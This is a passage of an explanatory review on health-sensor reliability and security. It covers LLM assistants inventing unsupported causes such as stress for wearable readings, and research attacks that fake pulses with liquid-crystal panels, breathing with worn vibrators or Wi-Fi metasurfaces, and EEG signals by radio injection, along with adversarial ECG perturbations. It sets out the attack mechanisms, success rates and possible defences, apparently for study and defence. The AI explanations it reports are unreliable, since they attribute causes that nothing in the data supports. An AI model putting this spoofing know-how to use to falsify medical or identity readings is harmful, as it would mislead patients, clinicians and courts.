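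A high score would not show that a model can recognise bad data. The benchmark calculates its correct answers from the recorded numbers, so a model can get full marks for describing a rise in heart rate that appeared only because the user switched to a new watch.

Explaining a change is harder still, because the cause is often missing from the data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, selected days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood fell at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. They gave three small LLMs the data for that day and the days just before it, and the models produced 14,922 explanations. Another LLM checked each explanation for 16 kinds of unsupported claim. When the models were simply asked what may have caused the change, the average explanation contained two or three of these. Typically the model described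 the data correctly but attributed the change to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without evidence. If a student's daily measurements follow a bell curve, about 16% of days would meet the threshold by chance, so many of the selected days may have needed no explanation.

Adding more data did not reliably reduce unsupported claims. In the dataset with students' calendars and deadlines, including that information left the rate almost unchanged, perhaps because a deadline makes it easier to write a story about stress. Instructions to stay within the evidence reduced unsupported claims by 37% to 42% on average, but the effect varied widely by model, with reductions of about 60% for GPT-5-nano and 6% to 18% for Qwen-2.5-7B. A cautiously worded claim such as "may suggest stress" is still unsupported if nothing in the data indicates stress.

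The models seldom overlooked missing data, which suggests that they can allow for gaps that are visible in their input. The results may not carry over to commercial assistants, which use larger models. The scoring also involves judgement. When two of the researchers checked 100 explanations, they agreed in 75% of cases on whether the explanation contained any unsupported claim.

### A loose band and an anxious user

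Suppose someone sleeps with a slightly loose watch band. The Los Angeles Times' *Are Health Trackers Making Us Healthier, or Just More Anxious?* lists loose bands among the causes of false heart-rate alerts. For HRV, the effect depends on how the software repairs missing beats. In the earlier RMSSD example, a missed beat left one gap of 1,640 milliseconds. If the software splits it into two equal gaps of 820, between neighbours of 800 and 840, the heartbeat looks far too even and RMSSD falls well below its true value of 54:

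√( (20² + 0² + 20²) / 3 ) ≈ 16

Enough of these repairs could lower the night's average to 34 milliseconds, from the wearer's usual 50. The assistant would compare the two figures, and the wearer, who already worries about their heart, would read that their recovery is poor, probably because of stress.

| Step | What goes wrong | Check that would stop the error |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | The sensor misses beats | Test skin contact and reject stretches with a poor signal |
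| Vendor's summary | Repaired beats count as measured ones | Count the repairs and withhold the nightly figure if there are too many |
| Transfer to the phone | Only the figure of 34 arrives | Send the share of usable signal and the device model with it |
| Prompt | The bad night looks like any other row | Run code that compares HRV with resting heart rate and breathing, and wait for a second night |
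| Model | It supplies stress as the cause | Make it separate data from guesses and ask about the band |
| Message | "Recovery is poor" sounds like a diagnosis | Report an unreliable reading and give no verdict |

The early checks matter most because the later ones can use only the information that is left. Waiting for a second night, for instance, does not help if the band stays loose. Signing the data would not help either, because the reading did come from the wearer's own watch.

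Strict checks on recording quality could discard the nights on which HRV really fell, because a feverish person may toss and turn, which disturbs the signal. An assistant that reports "no reliable reading" is safer than one that invents a cause, but it may also miss an illness.

### What conversation can add

A chatbot can ask about things a watch cannot determine, such as whether the wearer has a cold or had a late night. In the example, one question about the band could settle the matter. OpenAI reports that its newer models are better at asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty, and that physicians tested the product extensively before release.

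The correction may not last, though. ChatGPT cannot change anything in Apple Health, so the false reading stays there and can distort later comparisons. ChatGPT's memory may preserve the user's explanation, but only if the user has switched it on. A screenshot in Boxall's article shows Google's Health Coach failing to update an entry after someone changed the type of workout.

Some systems, such as the health agent in *RubricsTree* (2026), check whether they have enough data before they answer and retrieve more if something is missing. For example, if the agent has a blood glucose value but needs fasting insulin to calculate insulin resistance, it searches for the insulin value. This check catches missing data, but the HRV of 34 is present and looks complete.

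Lee and colleagues at Google found some evidence that better calculations lead to better advice. The same LLM wrote two 12-week plans for each person, one using only their wearable history and one also using the formula and simulations. Lifestyle coaches who did not know which was which preferred the second plan in 71.4% of comparisons. The preference fell to 60% for people who were very active but slept too little, partly because some plans recommended more steps to people already walking 10,000 to 14,000 a day. The coaches only judged the written plans, so the study does not show whether anyone would follow them or become healthier.

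Users may struggle to notice when an assistant has gone wrong. In a UK poll of 2,000 adults that Boxall cites, 60% had at some point failed to understand their wearable data. More than 60% searched online for answers, while 28% consulted a medical professional. Scott Braunstein, a physician quoted by the Los Angeles Times, says patients often cannot tell a false alarm from an early sign of illness.

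Doctors may make the opposite mistake and dismiss useful readings. Boxall showed his readings to doctors, nurses and paramedics, who dismissed them as unreliable. But Braunstein describes a patient whose Apple Watch showed a raised heart rate for several days, and tests revealed a dangerously overactive thyroid. Braunstein worries much less about a raised heart rate that lasts twenty minutes without symptoms.

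## Imitated heartbeats and breathing in smartwatches and radar

In all the errors described so far, a sensor or model misread a real body. A presentation attack puts an imitation of a body in front of the sensor and doesn't require hacking the device. For example, a printed photograph can fool face recognition. A pulse is harder to imitate because it moves, but researchers have done it with light, vibration and radio reflections.

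### A pulse inferred from light

A PPG sensor measures how much of its own light comes back, and nothing else. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart*, describe this with the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light that gets through a material to what the material contains:

I(t) = I₀ · A(t) = I₀ · e^(−Σ εᵢcᵢlᵢ)

I₀ is the light that the sensor sends out, and I(t) is the light that returns at time t. A(t) is the fraction that returns after passing through the skin. The exponent adds up the absorption in each layer of skin, numbered i. In layer i, εᵢ is how strongly the light-absorbing substance absorbs light, cᵢ is its concentration, and lᵢ is the length of the light's path.

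Most of these terms barely change from one second to the next. But with each heartbeat the arteries fill, so the light crosses more blood and the sum grows. If the sum grows by 0.02, the returning light falls by about 2%, because e^(−0.02) ≈ 0.98. Software counts each such dip as a beat.

Real skin also scatters light, so the formula is an idealisation. The security problem is that the sensor receives only the product I₀ · A(t), which does not show whether blood, a moving arm or a sheet of glass changed A(t).

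### A panel in place of skin

Wang and colleagues' FakePPG attack puts a liquid-crystal panel where the skin should be. Like a pixel in a display, the panel gets lighter or darker as its voltage changes. When it darkens slightly, less of the sensor's light returns, just as when an artery fills with blood. The panel filters polarised light, whereas skin absorbs and scatters light, but the detector measures only intensity and so cannot register this difference.

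Software calculates how the panel should darken over time. It starts from a few seconds of the target's real pulse and builds an artificial beat from overlapping bumps, since a pulse wave has a main peak and a smaller second one. It then displays the beat to a practice sensor, compares the reading with the real pulse, and adjusts the shape slightly, keeping the changes that bring the two closer. The attacker needs a practice sensor because commercial watches generally do not give access to their raw signal.

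Identification software identifies people by the shape of their heartbeats, which differs from person to person. The timing of the beats indicates the state of the heart. In atrial fibrillation (AFib), a rhythm disorder that can lead to stroke, both the gaps between beats and the height of the pulse waves fluctuate abnormally. FakePPG keeps the target's beat shape and takes the pattern of gaps and heights from public recordings of patients or healthy people. It can give a healthy person's pulse the rhythm of a diseased heart, or give a patient's pulse a healthy rhythm.

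Many sensors have a feature that might seem to prevent all this. Wang and colleagues estimate that 82% of PPG sensors cancel ambient light. A common way to do so is to take one reading with the sensor's lamp on and another with it off, and subtract. If B is the light from the room, the result is

(I₀ · A(t) + B) − B = I₀ · A(t)

Subtracting B defeats an attacker who shines a flickering light at the sensor. It does not stop FakePPG, which changes A(t), the part of the signal the sensor keeps, without adding light.

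### Success in the laboratory and on products

The experiments used the pulses of 36 people. The team recorded 30 healthy people aged 20 to 30 and took the other six pulses from a public dataset. It tested the fake pulses on three commercial sensors. Because manufacturers rarely disclose how their software works, the team wrote its own AFib detector and five identification systems based on published ones. A second round of tests used finished products.

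| Target | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AFib detector | It accepts a fake as AFib or as normal, as intended | 96.7% |
| Identification systems | At least one of ten attempts passes as the chosen person | 91.2% |
| Identification systems | A single attempt passes | About 60% |
| Commercial products, heart rate | The display is within 5% of the chosen value | 90% |
| Commercial products, HRV and AFib | The product records the chosen heart state | 80% |

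Nearly 9% of impersonations failed ten times in a row. If every attempt on every person had an independent 60% chance of success, only about one in 10,000 would do so (0.4¹⁰), so the failures must cluster on certain people. Limiting login attempts would help, but it would give the least protection to people whose pulse is easy to copy.

One cause of the clustering was noise. On the noisiest of the three sensors, the attack succeeded against 69.7% of women and 94.5% of men. Women tend to have less blood flow in the fingertips, so the software had poorer recordings to copy. The gap disappeared on a cleaner sensor. Wang and colleagues point out that if manufacturers fit a brighter lamp, the sensor gets a cleaner signal from the fake pulse as well as the real one.

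The 91.2% also depends on the kind of test. The software matched each pulse to one of the people it had learned, so a fake only had to resemble its target more than it resembled anyone else in the set. A login that also rejects unfamiliar pulses might be harder to fool. Such logins are still mostly prototypes, like the smartwatch tested on 26 people in *Know Me by My Pulse* (Shao, Liang and colleagues, 2025). This is why the identity results come only from the team's own systems.

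Wang and colleagues conclude that race and skin colour make virtually no difference to the success rate, based on rates of 90.0% for the six people from the public dataset, whose participants were mainly European, and 91.4% for their own volunteers, who were all Asian. This is weak evidence about people with dark skin, which absorbs more of the green light that most watches use.

The finished products included watches from Apple and Huawei, a Samsung phone with a pulse sensor, a medical-grade pulse oximeter and two third-party heart apps. The team counted a product as compromised if one of five attempts worked, and every product met that criterion. The Huawei watch stored both a false AFib risk and a false normal result. Even an app that reads the pulse through a phone's camera accepted the fake pulse.

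The watches' wrist detection caused most of the failed attempts on HRV and AFib features by interrupting the measurement when the signal strayed too far from normal. It is designed to detect when someone takes the watch off, but in these tests it acted as rudimentary liveness detection. The team could bypass it, but not every time.

FakePPG could not forge blood oxygen readings. A sensor calculates blood oxygen from the difference between how blood absorbs red and infrared light, and FakePPG cannot adjust the two separately. A pulse check that required several colours of light to change in the right proportions might therefore stop this device, but Wang and colleagues expect that more specialised equipment could produce better forgeries.

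### A second chest under the clothes

Breathing radar has no skin contact to imitate, but it depends on a similar inference. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, a survey of attacks on radio sensing, give the delay of a radar echo as τ = 2d/c, where d is the distance to the reflecting surface and c is the speed of light. The movement of a chest changes this delay by far too little to time directly. It does shift the echo's phase, meaning its position within the cycle of the wave:

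Δφ = 4πΔd / λ

Δd is the distance the reflecting surface moves and λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 4 millimetres, a movement of 1 millimetre shifts the echo by half a cycle, and a movement of 0.1 millimetres shifts it by 18 degrees. Radar with such short waves can therefore detect breathing and the much fainter vibration of the heartbeat. However, a surface other than a chest produces the same shift if it moves the same distance.

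Researchers from Yeshiva University and three other American universities presented an attack that fakes vital signs at the networking conference INFOCOM in 2026. According to DeFusco's article for Yeshiva, *Researchers Demonstrate How Wearable Devices Could Fake Vital Signs*, the attacker first uses a radar in a shared space to record the target's chest movements. A small programmable device under the attacker's clothing then reproduces them as vibrations. A radar that identifies people by their breathing may mistake the attacker for the target, and a health monitor may record false vital signs.

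The attacker's own chest gets in the way, because it keeps moving too. In the simplest picture, the radar receives the sum of both movements, so the device has to supply the difference:

device's movement = target's movement − wearer's own movement

FakePPG could replace the body altogether, whereas this attack has to work with the wearer's real body. The device therefore measures the wearer's chest movements, and machine-learning models keep correcting the vibration. Yucheng Xie, one of the researchers, says the false signal would be far less convincing without this correction.

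In tests with eight participants over six months, the method succeeded more than 80% of the time across several scenarios. DeFusco does not break the figure down by task or state how many attempts it allows. The article also does not report whether a recording from the first month still worked in the sixth, which would matter to an attacker who could make only one recording.

Eight people are too few to establish how widely the attack would work. Even if the device had imitated all eight perfectly, the share of people who can be imitated could still be only 69%. At that rate, all eight people in a random sample could be imitated about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

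### Breathing without a chest

In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) imitate the radio reflection of a moving chest without using one. They target Wi-Fi sensing, which uses ordinary network signals instead of a dedicated radar. Radio waves travel between devices both directly and by reflecting off walls, furniture and people, so a person's breathing slightly changes the combined signal that arrives.

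The attacker adds a metasurface, a flat panel of small reflectors that electronics can switch. The receiver then measures

H = H_static + H_event + H_meta(c)

H is the receiver's full measurement of the signal path. H_static is the contribution of the direct path and the walls, H_event is that of a person who moves or breathes, and H_meta(c) is that of the panel with its reflectors in arrangement c. To fake an event in a still room, the attacker needs arrangements that bring H_meta(c) close to the H_event of a genuine recording.

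The panel had 256 reflectors with two states each, which allows 2²⁵⁶ arrangements, far too many to test. The team trained a neural network to predict the effect of an arrangement, then used it to search for a good arrangement for each moment of the recording.

Kortz and colleagues call a successful imitation a physical deepfake and set a strict standard for it:

D(M_fake, M_genuine) ≤ δ

M is the raw measurement, D is a measure of distance, and δ is the difference expected from noise between two measurements of the same scene. If a fake is within δ of the real measurement, no software that has only this measurement can detect it. Earlier attacks with metasurfaces copied a single feature, such as the frequency shift that movement causes. They could mislead a classifier that used this feature, but left abrupt jumps in the raw signal that no person would produce.

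The study tested breathing but not heartbeats or chest radar. While someone took 10 breaths a minute, the team recorded the feedback that Wi-Fi devices exchange about their connection, then used the panel to reproduce that feedback. Three published methods estimated 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute from the reproduced feedback, compared with 10.5, 10.0 and 10.2 from the genuine recording. The attacker did not need to know which method was in use.

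The match is good, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Steady breathing at a single rate is easier to copy than a night's sleep with sighs, pauses and turns. Wi-Fi devices also send this feedback unencrypted, so the attacker could see how each arrangement of the panel changed it.

The team tested faked breathing only in the setting where the attacker could listen in. In the harder settings, where the attacker could not, it tested faked activities instead. A classifier for clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving labelled 92% of genuine recordings correctly. It gave fakes the label the attacker wanted 58% of the time when the attacker had an antenna in the same room, and 34% when the attacker had practised on a replica of the setup in another room. Random guessing would give 20%.

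The attack also assumes that the surroundings stay the same between preparation and use. If someone moves a chair or walks past, the arrangements may no longer fit. A person who is breathing normally adds their own H_event, which the attack does not cancel, so it is better suited to faking a breathing person in an empty room than to changing a patient's breathing rate. More worryingly, it might hide the fact that a patient has stopped breathing, because a motionless body adds almost nothing to the signal, which is close to the conditions the attack requires. Kortz and colleagues did not test this case.

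### Who can get close enough

All three attacks require preparation and physical access. FakePPG works only within a few centimetres of the sensor. It copied the pulses of people sitting calmly at a desk, and when an attacker held the panel by hand instead of fixing it to a stand, the success rate of single attempts fell from 93% to 60%. The radar attacker needs an earlier recording of the target and has to wear the device, and the metasurface has to be near the Wi-Fi equipment. A stranger might manage the FakePPG attack on a watch left charging in a café, but the other two would be too much trouble for most strangers.

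The wearer can also be the attacker. Wang and colleagues note that courts have begun to accept data from wearables as evidence. They imagine a suspect who fabricates a heart-rate record as an alibi, and a claimant who fakes a heart problem to obtain compensation. Such people have unlimited time and can use their own pulse as the model for the fake. A modest success rate is enough for them, because they need only one convincing record and can hide the failed attempts.

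The FakePPG study also describes scenarios in which a carer hides signs of AFib from a dependent patient's watch, and a clinic fakes abnormal readings to sell unnecessary examinations. The clinic's fraud is more plausible on present evidence, because a screening test takes less than a minute, as did the fake rhythms in the experiments. To hide AFib from a watch that measures throughout the night, the carer would have to keep up the deception for hours on a person who might wake, and the study reports no such trial.

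In the radar attack, the person in front of the sensor wears the device, so the attack suits an impostor or a patient who wants to appear healthier or sicker than they are. A carer would have to persuade or deceive the patient into wearing it. The metasurface could be more useful to a carer because it needs no contact with the patient and could stay in the room, but only if the room remains still.

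### Checking for a living body

Liveness detection tries to confirm that the signal comes from a living person who is present now. The studies suggest several ways to do this, and measures that would make the signal harder to imitate.

| Defence | Attack it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Look for traces of the panel in the raw light signal | FakePPG | Tested: up to 99.3% accuracy |
| Compare the pulse with body movement or temperature | FakePPG | Proposed only |
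| Compare chest vibrations with those of the face | Device under the clothes | Suggested, with no test reported |
| Encrypt the Wi-Fi feedback | Metasurface, when the attacker listens in | Proposed only |
| Use more antennas and frequencies and check that they agree | Metasurface | Proposed; laboratory tests show that imitation gets harder |

The only detector with a test result works because the panel changes in small steps, while skin changes smoothly. If a sensor samples fast enough, the steps appear in its raw signal as unusual high frequencies. The filters that clean up a pulse signal remove most of these frequencies, and accuracy dropped to 81.9% when Wang and colleagues applied the detector after filtering. A manufacturer would therefore need to run the detector before filtering, which requires some extra processing. An attacker with a better panel could produce smaller steps and might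 avoid detection.

A detector with 99.3% accuracy can also raise false alarms. The study does not give a false alarm rate, but if the detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of genuine pulses, a watch that ran the check once a minute for 16 hours would raise about seven false alarms a day. Running the check only when the result matters, such as before a login or an AFib report, would be more practical.

Comparing the signal with another sensor's readings can expose a fake even if the attacker's equipment has no flaws. Most watches already contain a motion sensor, and many can measure temperature. Warmth shows only that somebody is there, not that the pulse is theirs. A stricter check would compare timing, for example of arm movements and the disturbances they should cause in the light signal. A radar could similarly compare the chest with the face, where the same heart causes faint vibrations. The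 attacker would then need a second device, synchronised with the first, on a part of the body that clothes do not usually cover.

Wang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to deceive several related sensors at once. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues were less optimistic in their review of sensor attacks. Neither the FakePPG study nor DeFusco's article reports an attempt to do this, so it is unclear how much protection combining sensors would give.

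A sensor could also vary its own signal unpredictably and check that the response follows. With light, this would expose an attacker who shines a lamp at the sensor, because the attacker could not predict the pattern. It would do little against FakePPG, whose panel dims whatever light passes through it in the same proportion as skin would, so the response follows even random changes in I₀. It would also do little against a vibrating device on the chest, which reflects any radar wave that reaches it. A metasurface is more vulnerable because it works only within a certain band of frequencies, so Kortz and colleagues suggest that Wi-Fi sensors hop to frequencies outside that band.

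The alternative is to prompt a change in the body and check whether the signal changes with it. *PrivyWave* (2025) describes mechanical decoys that people wear to hide their heartbeat from unwanted wireless sensing. The paper acknowledges that someone could identify the real heartbeat by startling the wearer, since the heart would speed up and the decoys would not. A liveness check could use the same principle to detect a replayed pulse. Startling a heart patient would hardly be acceptable, but a monitor could ask for a short pause in breathing or a few deep breaths. That would not work for someone who is asleep or unconscious, and an attacker wearing a programmable device could prepare it for the request.

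Less predictable signals may be safer. *VoxAnchor* (2026), which describes a system that uses radar to check whether speech matches the vibrations of the speaker's throat, notes that heartbeats are easier to fake because they repeat. An attacker who has copied one heartbeat well has most of what is needed to fake later ones, whereas speech produces new vibrations with every syllable. But the paper leaves challenge-and-response radar checks to future work.

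Better liveness detection would also harm people who disguise their heartbeat for good reasons. Rice University's *Scientists camouflage heart rate from invasive radar-based surveillance* describes the case of an employer who uses a hidden sensor in a work computer to track an employee's heart rate and infer breaks, stress and alertness. Edward Knightly and Dora Zivanovic developed a way to hide the heart rate from such a radar. A check that reliably detected a false pulse in a hospital would also detect this employee's.

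## Radio interference in EEG headsets

The pulse and breathing attacks placed an imitation in front of the sensor. An attacker can instead use a radio transmitter to induce a false signal in an EEG headset's wiring. This technique, called signal injection, requires neither contact with the headset nor access to its software.

### Why EEG is exposed

An electrode on the scalp measures a few microvolts to tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt), while the spike in an ECG is typically around a thousand microvolts. An EEG headset therefore has to amplify its input far more than an ECG monitor does, and it also amplifies anything else that reaches the electrodes. Its wire leads act as antennas in a radio field.

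Headsets reject some interference because they measure the voltage difference between each electrode and a reference electrode elsewhere on the head. Interference that reaches both equally cancels out, but no two leads match perfectly. If interference adds 1,000 microvolts at the reference and 2% more at the other electrode, subtraction leaves 20 microvolts, which is about as large as the brain's signal.

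### How a radio wave comes to look like a brain wave

Radio waves oscillate millions of times a second or faster, while the brain rhythms that most EEG software uses oscillate at most a few dozen times. Ordinary EEG filters would remove a steady radio wave. The attacker therefore makes the strength of the wave rise and fall in the shape of a false brain wave, much as an AM radio station does with sound:

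r(t) = [1 + m(t)] cos(ωt)

Here m(t) is the false brain wave and ω sets the speed of the radio wave. An ideal amplifier would only make r larger, and the filter would then remove it. Real amplifiers also distort their input slightly, which in the simplest case adds a small term proportional to r²:

r² = ½[1 + m(t)]² + ½[1 + m(t)]² cos(2ωt)

The filter removes the second part, which oscillates at radio frequency. The first part equals ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)², so it contains the false brain wave, m(t), at a frequency that the filter lets through. Software that reads the filter's output receives the brain's signal and the attacker's added together.

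The leftover m(t)² makes the copy imperfect. If m is a pure tone, squaring it adds a second tone at twice the frequency. Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023), in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, observed such extra frequencies when they injected a tone. The tone was hard to see in the raw trace but obvious in a frequency plot. They then injected random noise confined to one of the frequency bands used to classify brain waves. The noise had no distinct pattern and blended with the real EEG in both views.

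### Six seizure detectors

Hossen and colleagues attached electrodes to a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity much as a scalp does, and connected them to an open-source EEG board from OpenBCI. They transmitted radio signals from about a metre away and recorded the interference the board picked up. They then scaled the interference to match a public set of EEG recordings, added it to those recordings digitally, and tested six classifiers trained to detect seizures on the result. The test set had 125 recordings, 25 of them with seizures.

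The false alarm rates below are for the 100 seizure-free recordings and follow from the accuracy and precision that the team published.

| Classifier | No interference | Injected tone | Injected band noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1% | 66% | 41% |
| Support vector machine | 1% | 89% | 91% |
| Decision tree | 2% | 12% | 48% |
| Random forest | 1% | 21% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours | 1% | 25% | 91% |
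| Neural network | 1% | 79% | 100% |

With the band noise, all six classifiers still detected every seizure, but two of them classified every recording as a seizure. Alerts from those two would be useless, because a family would either rush to the patient all day or stop responding, even to real seizures.

Missed seizures are more dangerous, and Hossen and colleagues warn that they could lead to brain damage or death, but the evidence that interference can cause them is weaker. In the worst case, a different tone made the decision tree miss nine of the 25 seizures, compared with one without interference. The missed seizures were a side effect, and the team leaves open whether an attacker could hide seizures on purpose.

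Hossen and colleagues point out that the attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier, unlike someone who computes an adversarial perturbation for a particular model. Without that knowledge, however, the attacker cannot easily predict the effect. Noise in one band cut the support vector machine's accuracy from 99% to 27%, while noise in another band left it at 98%.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose how strong the interference was relative to the EEG. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if that much interference got in, but not how much would reach a headset on a person's head.

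### Taking over working applications

In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) successfully attacked three complete EEG applications: a virtual keyboard, a drone control and a meditation app. They injected signals into a research-grade device from Neuroelectrics, an open-source device from OpenBCI and a consumer headset from Muse.

On the keyboard, they could enter any character they chose. Wu and colleagues note that such a speller may be the only way for some people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, to express themselves without using their muscles. An attacker could make the speller write something the person did not intend, such as a refusal of treatment. The person might see the wrong letters appear but have no other way to object.

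The false control commands crashed the drone. Some brain-computer interfaces steer wheelchairs, and a false command could injure the user. *Brain-Hack* does not report a wheelchair test, and a wheelchair with its own obstacle detection might block a dangerous command.

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-49914* describes a false report of an "outstanding, calm meditation state" in the meditation app for the Muse 2. According to the entry, the app does not show that it is receiving a strong radio signal or warn that the report may be misleading. Spain's national cybersecurity institute lists the same flaw in INCIBE's *CVE-2023-49914* (2023) with a medium severity of 6.5 out of 10. The direct harm is small, but the user is less likely to notice the error than someone who sees a wrong letter. Neurofeedback apps teach people to relax by rewarding them with a better score when their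 brain activity changes, so false scores could reward the wrong brain activity.

The same false score could matter more at work. Wu and colleagues describe air traffic systems that estimate a controller's mental workload from EEG and use it to trigger automation. If interference made an overloaded controller look relaxed, the system might withhold help when the controller most needed it. Neither injection study tested such a system. Armengol-Urpi and colleagues warn of severe misdiagnoses in clinical EEG tests. The seizure results make this plausible, but a neurologist who reads the whole recording might notice something that a classifier would miss.

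Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) report in their review of neurotechnology security, *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, that the *Brain-Hack* attack has a range of about three metres and works through walls. Xu, writing for a Harvard science outlet, reports that distance and obstructions weakened it. A neighbour in the next room or a stranger in a café could still be close enough to carry out the attack. Hossen and colleagues suggest that stronger transmitters and more directional antennas could extend the range, but they did not test this.

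All of these results come from laboratories, and neither the two injection studies nor the 2026 review describes an attack on an EEG user elsewhere. This is only mildly reassuring, because a user whose app did not detect the interference would have nothing to report.

### One pulse or a whole scalp

Someone who fakes a pulse with light has to reproduce only one signal. An EEG headset may have many electrodes, each recording a different mixture of activity from large groups of brain cells. Bagley and colleagues argue that this makes EEG harder to spoof than ECG or PPG, because the attacker has to reproduce the relationships between channels as well as the waveform in each.

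A simple model shows why radio injection is poorly suited to this. If one antenna sends the false wave m(t), channel k records

xₖ(t) = sₖ(t) + gₖ m(t)

where sₖ is the real brain signal at that electrode and gₖ is how strongly its lead picks up the radio wave. The attacker chooses m, but gₖ depends on the length and position of each lead. If one lead picks up twice as much as another, the false signal in the first is always twice as large. Real brain activity has many sources that grow and fade separately, so the ratio between two channels keeps changing.

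Neither injection study reports overcoming this difficulty. Hossen and colleagues did not test whether their false signals were consistent across channels. Armengol-Urpi and colleagues used a research-grade device as well as simpler headsets, but they could succeed by making an application produce the right output, without imitating a whole brain. Some spellers, for example, make each key flicker at its own rate. When the user looks at a key, the visual part of the brain responds at the same rate, and the software selects the matching key. A false signal at that rate could select the key even if the signal's pattern across the scalp were wrong.

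Bagley and colleagues also argue that, in general, a false signal need only reproduce the features that the target system extracts. They doubt that more demanding software would be safe for long. A single intercepted session contains the relationships between a user's channels, so an attacker could use it to construct a false signal with the right pattern. Getting that pattern into a headset by radio would be harder, and neither study tried it. An attacker who can tamper with the data after measurement could insert the pattern more easily.

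Hossen and colleagues point out that false signals are also harder to recognise in EEG than in ECG, because EEG is noisier and less predictable. A heartbeat has a familiar shape, so a poor imitation stands out, whereas strange-looking EEG may come from a blink, a clenched jaw or a loose electrode. EEG is therefore harder to copy exactly, but a crude copy is more likely to go undetected unless the software compares channels.

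Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) would avoid the problem with the leads because it measures brain activity with light, tracking changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Bagley and colleagues know of no spoofing attack designed for fNIRS, but they attribute this to the systems being new rather than inherently resistant.

### Keeping false brain waves out

Shielding blocks some of the radio energy before it reaches the circuits. Designers can twist pairs of wires together, add magnetic components that suppress high frequencies, or enclose the equipment in metal. According to Bagley and colleagues, robust protection would require heavy shielding, which is incompatible with a wearable headset. A hospital could use a shielded room instead, but Hossen and colleagues caution that such rooms may not remove all interference and that even shielded sensors can remain vulnerable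 to deliberately injected signals.

A filter's position matters as much as its quality. A filter in front of the amplifier can remove the radio wave before distortion turns it into a false brain wave. After the amplifier, filtering is too late because the false wave is in the same frequency range as the real one. Hossen and colleagues filtered every recording before classification, and the attacks in the table still worked. Filtering did help most classifiers against a badly chosen signal. When the injected tone was above the filter's cut-off, five of the six kept an accuracy of about 93% or more, but the support vector machine fell to 40%.

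A headset could also include a spare lead that runs alongside the others but does not touch the scalp. Since it should record no brain signal, anything on it that resembles brain activity must be interference. An ordinary reference electrode cannot do this because it is on the head and the amplifier subtracts its signal from the others. The spare lead would need to pick up radio waves much as the real leads do, or it could miss an attack. It would also react to harmless sources such as a nearby phone, so it might be best for the headset to pause and report an unreliable signal rather than an attack. Neither injection study reports testing such a lead. Detectors that look for statistical traces of radio interference exist for other sensors, but according to Bagley and colleagues, nobody has adapted them to brain-computer interfaces.

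Software could look for false signals by comparing channels, which requires no new hardware. A wave that rises and falls on every lead at the same time, in fixed proportions, would be suspicious. But many harmless disturbances, such as blinks, also appear on several electrodes at once, and a seizure can make large areas of the brain fire together. A strict check might therefore reject the recordings that matter most for seizure monitoring. Its false alarm rate would have to be measured on patients with epilepsy as well as on healthy volunteers, and neither injection study reports one.

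None of these measures would stop a replay attack that feeds an old recording into the system as data, because a genuine recording has the right pattern across channels. Bagley and colleagues call replay the simplest way to spoof EEG and report that many deployed systems lack both liveness detection and session binding, which ties a recording to its original session. A flickering speller could provide both by changing its flicker rates unpredictably and checking that the brain's response changes with them, since an old recording would contain responses to the old rates. This check would not work during sleep, nor would asking someone to hold their breath in front of a radar, and an attacker who can see the screen might adjust the false signal to match in time.

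## Altered recordings that mislead heart-rhythm and stress classifiers

The radio attacks on EEG headsets added interference whose effect on a classifier was hard to predict. An attacker who can edit a recording after measurement has much finer control. They can adjust each value separately, paste in part of another person's recording, or corrupt the examples a model learns from. Researchers have tried all three methods on software that classifies heart rhythms or stress.

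### A small change computed for one model

Suppose x is an ECG recording, written as a list of voltages, and f is a classifier that labels it correctly. An adversarial perturbation is a second list of numbers, δ, for which

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with |δₜ| ≤ ε for every t

Here t is a position in the recording, and ε is a limit small enough that a doctor would read the altered recording the same way as the original. An attacker who wants a recording of a diseased heart to be labelled healthy needs a targeted attack, which is Wu and colleagues' term for an attack that produces a particular wrong label.

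It may seem odd that such small changes can alter the answer. Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that the networks they study behave almost linearly when the input changes very little. The score for the correct label then shifts by

Δz ≈ w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

where wₜ is how strongly the score responds to the value at position t. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of each δₜ so that every term lowers the score. Take a recording of 9,000 values, with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.05. Each term contributes only 0.0005, but together they lower the score by 4.5. Random noise of the same size pushes the score up as often as down, so it typically shifts the total by only about 0.05.

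Ma and Liang tested a network on heartbeats from 47 people in the public MIT-BIH dataset. Their score combines accuracy on clean data with average accuracy over a range of noise levels. The undefended network scored 93% with random noise and 44% with adversarial perturbations.

### From jagged to smooth

The simplest way to compute a perturbation is

δₜ = ε · sign(∂L/∂xₜ)

L is the classifier's error, and the derivative shows whether raising the value at t would increase it. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the full ε. If two neighbouring values move in opposite directions, a step of 2ε appears between them. Such steps are hard to see among the millions of pixels in a photograph, but an ECG is a single line, and they give it square edges that no heart produces. Stronger methods repeat the calculation many times but leave the same kind of edges.

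Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, removed the jumps by replacing each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of its neighbours. Smoothing a finished perturbation can weaken it, though. If five neighbouring values are ε, −ε, ε, ε and −ε, replacing each of the middle three with the unweighted average of itself and its two neighbours gives ε/3 each time. This removes the jumps, but also most of the effect the attacker computed. Han and colleagues therefore searched for the perturbation that caused the largest error after smoothing.

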